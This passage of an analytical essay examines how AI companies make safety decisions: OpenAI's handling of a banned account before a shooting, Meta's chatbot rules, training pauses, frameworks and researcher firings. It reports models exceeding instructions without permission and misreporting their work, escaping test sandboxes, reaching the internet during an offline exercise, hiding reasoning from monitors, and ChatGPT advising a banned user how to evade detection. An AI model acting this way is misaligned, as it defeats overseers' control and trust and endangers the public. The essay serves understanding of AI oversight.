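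OpenAI has given the court facts that fit this defence. It said the account averaged about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 and about three a day from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Even close monitoring might therefore not have revealed where she would attack. But much of that period came after the June decision, so the figures are weak evidence of what the reviewers knew. Follman also reports that her last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about when shootings happen during school hours.

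The strongest objection to OpenAI's decision is that the company had already judged the account dangerous enough to ban. Privacy is a reason for a company to hesitate before calling the police, but a ban alone leaves a potentially violent person free to open another account, as Van Rootselaar did. OpenAI could also have made a serious effort to detect her return, which would not have required a police report.

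### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it is now better at detecting repeat offenders and has expanded its protocol for referring cases to the police. Under this protocol, it would report Van Rootselaar's first account if it found the account today. The company has thus accepted that its old approach led to the wrong decision in this case.

The new rule is less clear. In April 2026, OpenAI still wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If those words remain the test, OpenAI must now be interpreting them more broadly. Outsiders would learn more from the number of accounts it bans for violence each year and the number it refers to the police. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had taken no meaningful steps to address the concerns of survivors and families.

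### Whether money influenced the decision

A commercial motive has been alleged in this case, but nobody has publicly shown one. Reporting a single teenager to the police would have cost OpenAI almost no revenue and would not have delayed a product. In the GPT-4o launch and the requests for more monitoring, by contrast, the safer choice would have taken time or computing power.

A policy of frequent referrals could be more expensive. Users might confide less in ChatGPT, or leave, if they knew that employees could read their conversations and call the police. OpenAI would also need more reviewers. These are commercial reasons to prefer a high threshold for referral, but a company that cared only about privacy might choose the same threshold.

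The plaintiffs' theory is mainly about reputation. Their lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, accused Lehane of worrying about the political and public-relations fallout, although OpenAI says Lehane took no part. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that nobody checks AI companies' safety systems except people who profit from the technology. This is a good argument for outside oversight, but it doesn't establish why OpenAI made this decision.

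Notes from the June 2025 review could settle much of the dispute, especially if they record who rejected the recommendation and the reason they gave. Earlier drafts of the referral rule might show whether anyone discussed losing users. British Columbia argues that OpenAI's internal review records are in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

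OpenAI wants the shooter's full chat history to stay sealed, arguing that publication could harm the police investigation. It is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce information about its policies and practices (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Companies facing lawsuits often resist such requests, so OpenAI's resistance isn't evidence of a commercial motive.

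### Meta's rules for chatbots

Meta's written rules went further than OpenAI's threshold because they expressly approved the conduct that later caused outrage. Reuters obtained the company's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of rules on what its chatbots could acceptably say, and published its findings in August 2025. Global News reported them in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

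The standards permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child's attractiveness. One example of an acceptable answer praised the body of an eight-year-old. The standards did prohibit chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it. Staff and contractors used it when they built and trained Meta's AI products. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz, the Reuters reporter, called it an "operational document" rather than a loose set of ideas for future guidelines.

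Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters sent questions, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited sexualised content about children. He also said Meta had not revised some other passages Reuters had raised, such as one that let the chatbot write false claims about a public figure if it added a disclaimer. Meta declined to provide the updated version.

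Horwitz said Meta maintained that its senior policy staff had never intended to authorise such conversations. That may be true, since an approver could easily miss one passage in 200 pages. But the passage explained why the answer was acceptable, so it was unlikely to be a typing error. A letter from US Senator Markey's office criticised Meta for revising the guidelines only after Reuters had exposed them.

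According to records from a separate lawsuit by the state of New Mexico, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions (Reuters, *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, 2026). One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" to turn the AI off, but that leaders of the generative AI group had resisted (Engadget, *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*). The same records indicate that Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations with minors.

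IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online* reports that Stone called the state's account inaccurate and selective. The employees' messages are about who could use the chatbots and whether parents could turn them off, so they don't show whether anyone objected to the passage in the content standards.

It is again uncertain whether the motive was commercial. Horwitz described an industry in a hurry to find profitable uses for AI and said that Meta's aim was to keep users engaged. He added that it was still unclear to him how digital companions would make much money. The New Mexico records are better evidence that leaders rejected safety staff's advice than of why they did.

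### How a threshold replaces a judgement

Whether someone is dangerous is a matter of judgement, and experienced reviewers may decide it partly from details that fit no category. A threshold replaces that judgement with the narrower question of whether the facts match certain words. OpenAI's rule required a threat to be both credible and imminent, so someone who described an attack in convincing detail but mentioned no date could be a credible threat without being an imminent one.

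The attack came eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right that in June it was not imminent in the ordinary sense of the word. In that case, employees who wanted a referral would have had to argue against the rule itself, and they could have lost even if they were right about the person.

A manager who has to explain why a case doesn't meet the threshold can say "It isn't imminent", which ends the discussion without anyone having to say that the person is safe. Capability thresholds for AI models can have the same effect when a worrying result falls just short of one.

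Wording can also help users avoid detection. According to Follman, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT on her second account that OpenAI had banned the first. The chatbot reportedly explained why and advised her to present violent content as fictional or hypothetical. It sometimes refused her requests, but she could get around refusals by rewording them. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

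### How approval discourages objections

Approval of Meta's standards could have discouraged people from objecting to them. A contractor who found the passage about children disturbing would have seen that lawyers, policy staff and the chief ethicist had approved the document. The contractor might naturally have assumed that one of them had considered the problem and allowed it for a good reason. Objecting would also have meant telling several senior people that they had made a serious mistake.

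The approvers may have relied on each other similarly. A lawyer might check whether a rule creates legal liability and leave the ethics to the ethicist, who might assume that the engineers would prevent the worst cases. Each could then approve a passage they would not have defended alone. Meta's explanation that the passage was an error fits this account, though Meta has not described how the approval worked.

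This resembles the structural secrecy Vaughan found in NASA's launch reviews. Employees can see from a list of approvers who accepted a document, but not which pages each person read or whether anyone disagreed.

### Appeals, dissents and near misses

A company could keep its thresholds and approvals but make them easier to challenge. No published study seems to have tested the following changes at an AI company, so claims about their effects rest on argument.

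An appeal process would let staff bring a disputed decision to someone who did not make it. If OpenAI's reviewers could have appealed to an independent expert in threat assessment, the expert could have asked whether Van Rootselaar was dangerous even if the threat wasn't imminent. The expert would need the power to order a referral, because advice alone would leave the decision with the people who had already rejected one.

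Appeals would mean more people reading private conversations. If reviewers appealed 5% of the 10,000 cases in the earlier example, the expert would review about ten a week, which is manageable. But if only reviewers who wanted a referral could appeal, the process would steadily push the company towards over-reporting, so those who thought a referral unjustified should also be able to appeal, as long as urgent cases didn't have to wait.

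An appeals process would let contractors ask Meta to review a passage that senior staff had approved. The company could suspend the passage during the review, which would do little harm if it made the chatbot more cautious. Because the document is long, Meta would have to deal with many trivial complaints. Contractors might also fear losing their work if they objected, so they would need a way to appeal anonymously.

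A duty to record dissent would require the company to write down who disagreed, why, and how the decision-maker replied. At OpenAI, such a record would probably have settled the main factual question in the lawsuits. Whoever rejected the referral would also have had to explain the decision by referring to the actual conversations, which is harder than writing "below threshold". At Meta, approvers could have signed only for the sections they had checked and attached any objections, so that nobody could treat one person's signature as approval of all 200 pages.

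The obvious drawback is legal risk. New Mexico's attorney general obtained the Meta employees' messages through the lawsuit, and lawyers at other companies will have noticed and may advise staff to write as little as possible. Reviewers might also recommend a referral in every doubtful case to avoid being on record as having dismissed someone who later kills. A company could reduce this pressure by recording the reasons against referrals with equal care and by not punishing honest misjudgements.

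A review of near misses would look again at cases that fell just short of a threshold, before anyone knew whether they had ended badly. OpenAI could recheck accounts it had banned but not reported, and search for signs that the users had returned. Rechecking the 500 closest cases a year, at two hours each, would take 1,000 hours, or about half of one person's working year. The loss of privacy is a bigger drawback, because the company would have to keep data on people it had decided not to report. It would also rarely find out whether a user had hurt someone, so it could struggle to tell whether its threshold was too high.

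For Meta, the equivalent would be to read a sample of real chats that were acceptable under its standards. Reviewers would see how a rule worked with actual children, and they would be much less likely to approve those chats absent-mindedly than a line in a long document. Because the chats are children's private conversations, Meta would need to remove names and strictly limit access. Staff who had approved the rule might also accept the chats it allowed, so the reviewers should be people who had no part in writing it.

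## Safety frameworks that delayed a release, and frameworks that were rewritten

A written threshold can also work against a company's commercial interests. Between May 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted, delayed or cancelled work on several models, sometimes citing a rule. These cases are the strongest evidence that safety frameworks influence decisions, although most of the facts come from the companies.

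The table refers to two stages of building a model. In pretraining, the model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, it receives rewards for completing tasks.

| Restraint | Written rule | Trigger | Action | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic's threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction | Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed it | Filters on weapons-related requests and tighter security | From launch onwards, with no announced delay |
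| OpenAI's first training pause, summer 2026 | In part, the Critical threshold for cyberattacks | The Hugging Face break-in and early test results for Astra | Stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | Two weeks, but until August 28 for the largest run |
| Limits on GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The Critical threshold | Tests showed that Astra met it | Advanced hacking abilities only for selected testers at first | From launch, with no published end date |
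| OpenAI's second training pause, September 2026 | A safety case that assumed no internet access | An agent reached an outside chatbot | Stopped training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An unpublished standard for release | The model exceeded its instructions and misreported its work | Cancelled the planned October release | No new date announced |
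| Anthropic's pretraining delay, 2026 | None cited in press accounts | Security work, unrelated to any incident according to Anthropic | Postponed pretraining of new models | Six weeks |

### Filters for Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added filters that screened conversations for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and strengthened its protection against theft of the model. Холод's *СМИ* (2025), citing Axios, reports that this was the first model Anthropic had placed at the third of four levels on its internal risk scale.

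Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for these protections, though it hadn't established this. The version of its policy then in force required the company to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it.

Anthropic's safety framework is the best explanation for its decision to use the filters. Anthropic was not responding to a public accident, and no American law required them. Without the framework's rule, it could have argued that the evidence was too weak to justify the filters. But they cost much less than a missed launch would have, and Anthropic benefits from being seen to use them because it markets itself on safety.

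Eight days before the launch, Anthropic also made its policy easier to meet by no longer requiring security that could stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual access who might steal the model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that the company had weakened the requirement at the last minute. A late change like this is to be expected if the commitment problem is the main obstacle.

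### What the Critical threshold changed

OpenAI's handling of Astra is more detailed evidence that a threshold can affect decisions. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the unreleased model was Critical. It had reached this conclusion only the night before.

Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

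OpenAI already required monitoring whenever models as capable as Astra used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools once it decided in August that the model might be Critical. It therefore accepted an extra burden because of a written category, before it was sure that Astra belonged there.

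By September 1, OpenAI was sure that Astra had advanced hacking abilities. In one expert test, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. OpenAI decided to release the model but limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and to extend access later to people defending computer systems. It also warned ordinary customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

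The threshold explains these limits better than the Hugging Face break-in does. Astra took no part in the break-in, and the restrictions closely match the abilities that made it Critical. But the break-in was only weeks old, and another attack by an OpenAI model would have badly damaged the company's reputation. Executives might have restricted Astra even if the framework had never mentioned cyberattacks.

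The threshold also left OpenAI to decide when its safeguards were good enough. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had other filters to catch some of the rest. The company judged that the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as its framework requires, and began releasing Astra that week. It says it delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks, but it hasn't published the original launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long the rule delayed the launch.

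### Pauses after something went wrong

OpenAI's training pauses have resulted more from accidents than from thresholds. In July 2026 the company also suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that staff acted after seeing the model fail in new ways that the company's existing tests hadn't captured. They built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

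After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure.

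The Preparedness Framework had some influence here because it requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model as well as before release. After the early results for Astra, OpenAI therefore had a written reason to keep some work on hold. But OpenAI also said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The break-in had shown that the company's own tests posed a danger its rules on thresholds did not adequately cover.

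Months earlier, two employees had asked for better monitoring, and executives had reportedly told them that testing had to stay on schedule. The company abandoned that schedule within days of the break-in. The employees' emails may have made the problem easier to recognise, but the break-in had far more effect.

In September, a written document had a clearer effect. OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to carry out. During a search exercise that was supposed to be offline, an agent got around the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI said that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The incident disproved that assumption. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused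 other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system with another attack.

The agent did no reported damage, so fear of an immediate scandal is a weaker explanation for the decision to stop than it was in July. Under the safety case, the odd event counted as evidence that a condition for training no longer held. But OpenAI had written the safety case in the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in, and executives who remembered July would have had good reason to stop even without it.

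IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet. The 11 days appear to be counted from the incident on September 20. OpenAI announced the wider pause on September 25, so the wider pause may have lasted less than a week. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) adds that OpenAI decided to abandon the affected run and start a new one.

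The incident was also an early test of the rules OpenAI adopted in August. Its monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 千龙网. However, an automatic shutdown failed, and NDTV Profit reports that staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert was severe enough to fall under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. They still did better than the on-call staff in June, who let a similar evaluation continue.

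Anthropic restricted its training that summer after disclosing that its models had escaped from security tests. 千龙网 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. The reassignment was a commercial sacrifice because those engineers would otherwise have been building products.

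Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks, and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the purpose was to strengthen security. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If so, this delay is the hardest of the cases to attribute to an accident, but it isn't clear evidence that the framework worked. Anthropic had already removed its general commitment to pause. Amodei was also urging the whole industry to slow down, which would have been harder while his own company trained at full speed.

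### The model OpenAI withheld

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes two failures in testing. The model kept working beyond what a user had asked for, sometimes without permission. It was also more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done.

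Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI hasn't published a figure for that bar, such as how often a model may exceed its instructions, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a fixed standard or staff judged it unfit after seeing the results.

In 2025, after releasing a sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour such as deception as a reason to block a launch. That promise may have influenced OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest case so far of the company holding back a release partly because of such behaviour. But nobody at OpenAI appears to have cited the promise publicly, and it isn't known whether the model had done well in user trials, which would have made the decision a harder test of the promise.

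The staff's findings are the most direct explanation for the delay. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns. The head of safety systems seems to have supported them, which would have put them in a much stronger position than a tester who must persuade a hostile product team. The published accounts don't describe any executive arguing for release.

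Government attention may have contributed. The news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and a cautious decision would have been useful to announce then. But the Journal reported the delay first, so OpenAI may not have chosen the timing of the announcement. OpenAI's developer conference was also the next day, and the company would have had to tell developers something about the model.

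Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI less than it would have if the model had been its only new product. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that the company had introduced two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the previous week and promised more soon. Having something else to sell makes a safety warning easier to accept, as with the fallback plan for GPT-4o in 2024.

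### Three promises before and after revision

The companies rewrote some of their most important promises in the same period.

| Company and date | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | It would not pursue "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose" was to injure people | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk" | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |
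| Anthropic, February 2026 | Its policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind | It "would strongly consider" pausing in most cases |

Google made its weapons pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The pledge seems to have influenced Google's decision that October to withdraw from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would align with its AI principles, and that it lacked some of the required government certifications.

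In *Responsible AI* (2025), Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis defended the new principles by citing global competition over AI. They argued that democracies should lead its development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on goals including national security. Human Rights Watch replied that the change showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law.

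The new wording also refers to international law and human rights, so Google hasn't declared every weapon acceptable. But an employee could have cited the old pledge to reject a weapons project outright, while the new wording lets a manager approve the project and promise oversight. The change did not affect Google's separate safety framework. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes its provision for internal councils to review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

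The old and new versions of OpenAI's rule are harder to compare. The old risk levels took safeguards into account, so a dangerous model could qualify as medium risk if its protections were strong enough. The new thresholds depend only on what the model can do, and OpenAI then decides separately whether the safeguards are adequate. Allowing the release of models rated High is therefore a smaller change than it appears.

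The clause about rivals could matter more. OpenAI said in its announcement that before using the clause, it would confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

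Fortune collected the critics' replies. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, wrote that "what really governs their decisions is competitive pressure". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI, said a race to the bottom was speeding up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall that the company had updated the framework, but he objected to a different change, which ended the requirement to test models that OpenAI had fine-tuned (adapted with further training).

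If a company's safety promise depends on what its rivals do, any one careless rival can weaken it. Suppose OpenAI has five serious competitors, and each has an independent 10% chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If that happened, OpenAI could consider weakening its requirements, but it wouldn't have to. It does not appear to have used the clause for Astra, though it could have tried to argue that rivals' models were just as dangerous.

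Anthropic's change removed a commitment that many safety frameworks had shared. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before suitable safeguards are ready. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy, told TIME in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models' capabilities. He worried that without firm thresholds the danger could increase gradually, with no single moment when people would raise the alarm. His worry closely resembles Vaughan's account of how NASA came to accept damage to its boosters.

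Anthropic's argument about rivals could be correct, because a pause by one company does little for public safety if customers move to a more dangerous model. But every developer, including the most careless, can sincerely make the same argument. It also becomes stronger as competition increases, which is when the original promise would have been most useful.

Nobody has publicly shown that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic made these three revisions to rescue a particular product. The revisions fit a more gradual version of the commitment problem, in which a company gives up a promise before it has to choose between breaking it and losing money. The training pauses of 2026 are a reason not to treat the revisions as proof that the companies no longer cared about safety. Anthropic delayed pretraining after dropping its commitment to pause, and OpenAI stopped work that its framework didn't clearly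 require it to stop.

### Scoring companies against their promises

A broader test is to score companies on all their promises, including those that never cause a public dispute. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments arranged by the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed scoring guide to grade each company on public evidence that it did what it promised.

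OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was slightly above half. The companies did worst on securing their model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores depend on what companies disclose. A company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it would score zero, even if it had good security reasons for its silence. A company could also score well by describing measures that don't work. The events of 2026 showed that OpenAI's high score did not mean it was monitoring its riskiest tests.

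*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. A low score means the framework is incomplete or vague, so a company could follow its framework perfectly and still score badly.

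The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* from December 2025 combined both approaches. Its expert reviewers graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies received grades in the D range. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, which may influence what it chooses to measure, but its ranking of the companies broadly matches what others have found.

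None of these exercises measures whether a promise changed a decision. Zhu's study of revisions to the frameworks comes closer, because it shows how companies treat a commitment after making it, but it still compares documents. A better score for influence would count only the times when keeping a promise was expensive. For 2026, it would count the restrictions on Astra but not a blog post about testing. Outsiders would find few such cases to count, and the companies would know about many others.

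### OpenAI's requirements in November 2026

In November, OpenAI set out how it now manages risk from early training to public release. Throughout training, it requires safety cases with stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended. Models in advanced training have no live internet access. IT之家 reports that the company acknowledged these measures slow its releases, and OpenAI cites withholding GPT-6.1 Astra as an example.

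One of the changes lets OpenAI stop a model quickly. According to The Insider, every research job now needs permission from a central system called Control Room before the model can produce an answer. If staff or an automated monitor trigger a stop, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the models stay blocked until it works again. OpenAI had already applied this default to its most advanced research and was extending it to the rest. In September, by contrast, a failed automatic switch had left the agent running.

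Any job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. This gives staff a document to cite and forces someone to state the assumptions behind a test. It is less clear how demanding the approval is. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, described rigorous safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admitted it would struggle to make them as thorough as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

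OpenAI has also invited outsiders to check parts of this work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to some of the internal material that OpenAI's researchers use. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI linked the arrangement to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Government attention therefore probably explains this change better than it explains any of the pauses.

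In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that its deal with them falls short of what Altman promised. In September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Under the November agreement, a six-person team from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions, which is a useful protection.

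InfoCom reports that OpenAI said pausing unilaterally had hurt its competitive position, and that it had done so without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Altman and Brockman proposed shared standards that would require every developer to prove its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a set level of capability. They did not specify who would enforce these standards.

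### The dispute over unreleased models

In late November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic were alarmed by their companies' unreleased models. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, these sources said some models had hidden how they reached their answers or invented explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. In some tests, staff had found the models difficult or impossible to control.

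Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some of the employees think the problems can be fixed, while others want training to stop. There is also a debate about keeping the most powerful models for internal use. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* describes a compromise that would give access to a limited group of businesses and researchers, but some researchers consider even internal use risky.

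A rule about public release would do little to address the concerns of employees who fear internal use. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. A company could comply with its release policy by withholding a model and still expose outsiders to harm. It might also use the model to build a more powerful successor, which would reduce the benefit of withholding the first one.

Some employees also worry that executives will put profit before safety. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* reports that they consider executives "out of touch" with the severity of the risks. The published accounts are evidence of distrust, but they don't identify a particular warning that an executive rejected. They all rely on the same Axios report, so repetition across outlets doesn't make the claim more certain. The number of Axios's sources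 suggests that the concern extends beyond a few unhappy employees, though it is unclear how many work at each company.

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson, quoted by IBTimes UK, said that a model isn't safe just because it stays inside the company, and that Anthropic might hold back "even when it costs us". Both companies had shown earlier in the year that they would sometimes accept such costs. But in these statements, neither company named a test result that would make it stop training one of these models, or a person outside its leadership who could insist that it stop.

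## Protection for staff who raise concerns, and policies backed by law

The employees who told Axios in November 2026 about alarming unreleased models did so anonymously. Eight weeks earlier, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers after investigating a leak. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, which they denied.

OpenAI already had a speak-up policy, and California had a new law protecting some safety staff from retaliation. How much either helps an employee depends on whom she may tell, who investigates her report and what happens if the company breaks the rule.

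### What OpenAI's policy protects

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy gives employees the right to raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policies, and forbids harassing or retaliating against anyone who does. Employees can go to a manager or to human resources, compliance or legal staff. They can also use the Integrity Line, an anonymous service that OpenAI launched in April 2024.

Employees may also report to government agencies. OpenAI's examples are the federal agencies for labour relations, job discrimination and securities, and the California attorney general. For a tester who got a model to help with a biological weapon, the attorney general would be by far the most useful of these.

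Inside OpenAI, the compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of potential legal or policy violations. OpenAI says certain issues "may" also reach the board's Audit Committee. As with Anthropic's channel, a tester's finding about a model may fall outside this process, and the tester has no assurance that a director will hear of it.

The policy does not let current or former employees reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. An employee could therefore send evidence to the attorney general, but she could break her contract by showing the same evidence to a journalist or an outside safety researcher.

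### The 2024 dispute over exit agreements

OpenAI's rules for departing staff used to be much harsher. In May 2024, Vox reported that people leaving the company had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to the shares, but Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that included the threat. OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not take back their shares.

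That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from talking to regulators. The current policy addresses that complaint by explicitly giving staff the right to contact agencies.

Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised not to use them to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Like OpenAI, it has an anonymous reporting channel and bans retaliation.

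In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, says Anthropic told employees to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as the designs of its models. Anthropic employees can check that list before they speak, whereas the fired OpenAI researchers say they had no comparably clear rule.

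### Three researchers lose their jobs

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on AI safety at OpenAI. Balesni wanted AI companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable by humans, because monitors use it to detect misconduct. In the summer of 2026, he and some colleagues drafted a proposal for companies to renounce designs that would hide this reasoning. The researchers thought such designs could make models more capable as well as harder to control, so OpenAI could have lost a commercial advantage by adopting the proposal.

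Balesni discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He said he also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. Korbak was meanwhile the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's internal messaging system and the encrypted app Signal.

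On September 1, the technology news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI began a leak inquiry. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, the company fired them in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) dates the firings to October 1.

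The researchers have each described the reason they heard.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with a third party through unapproved channels | He was the contact for METR, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
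| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

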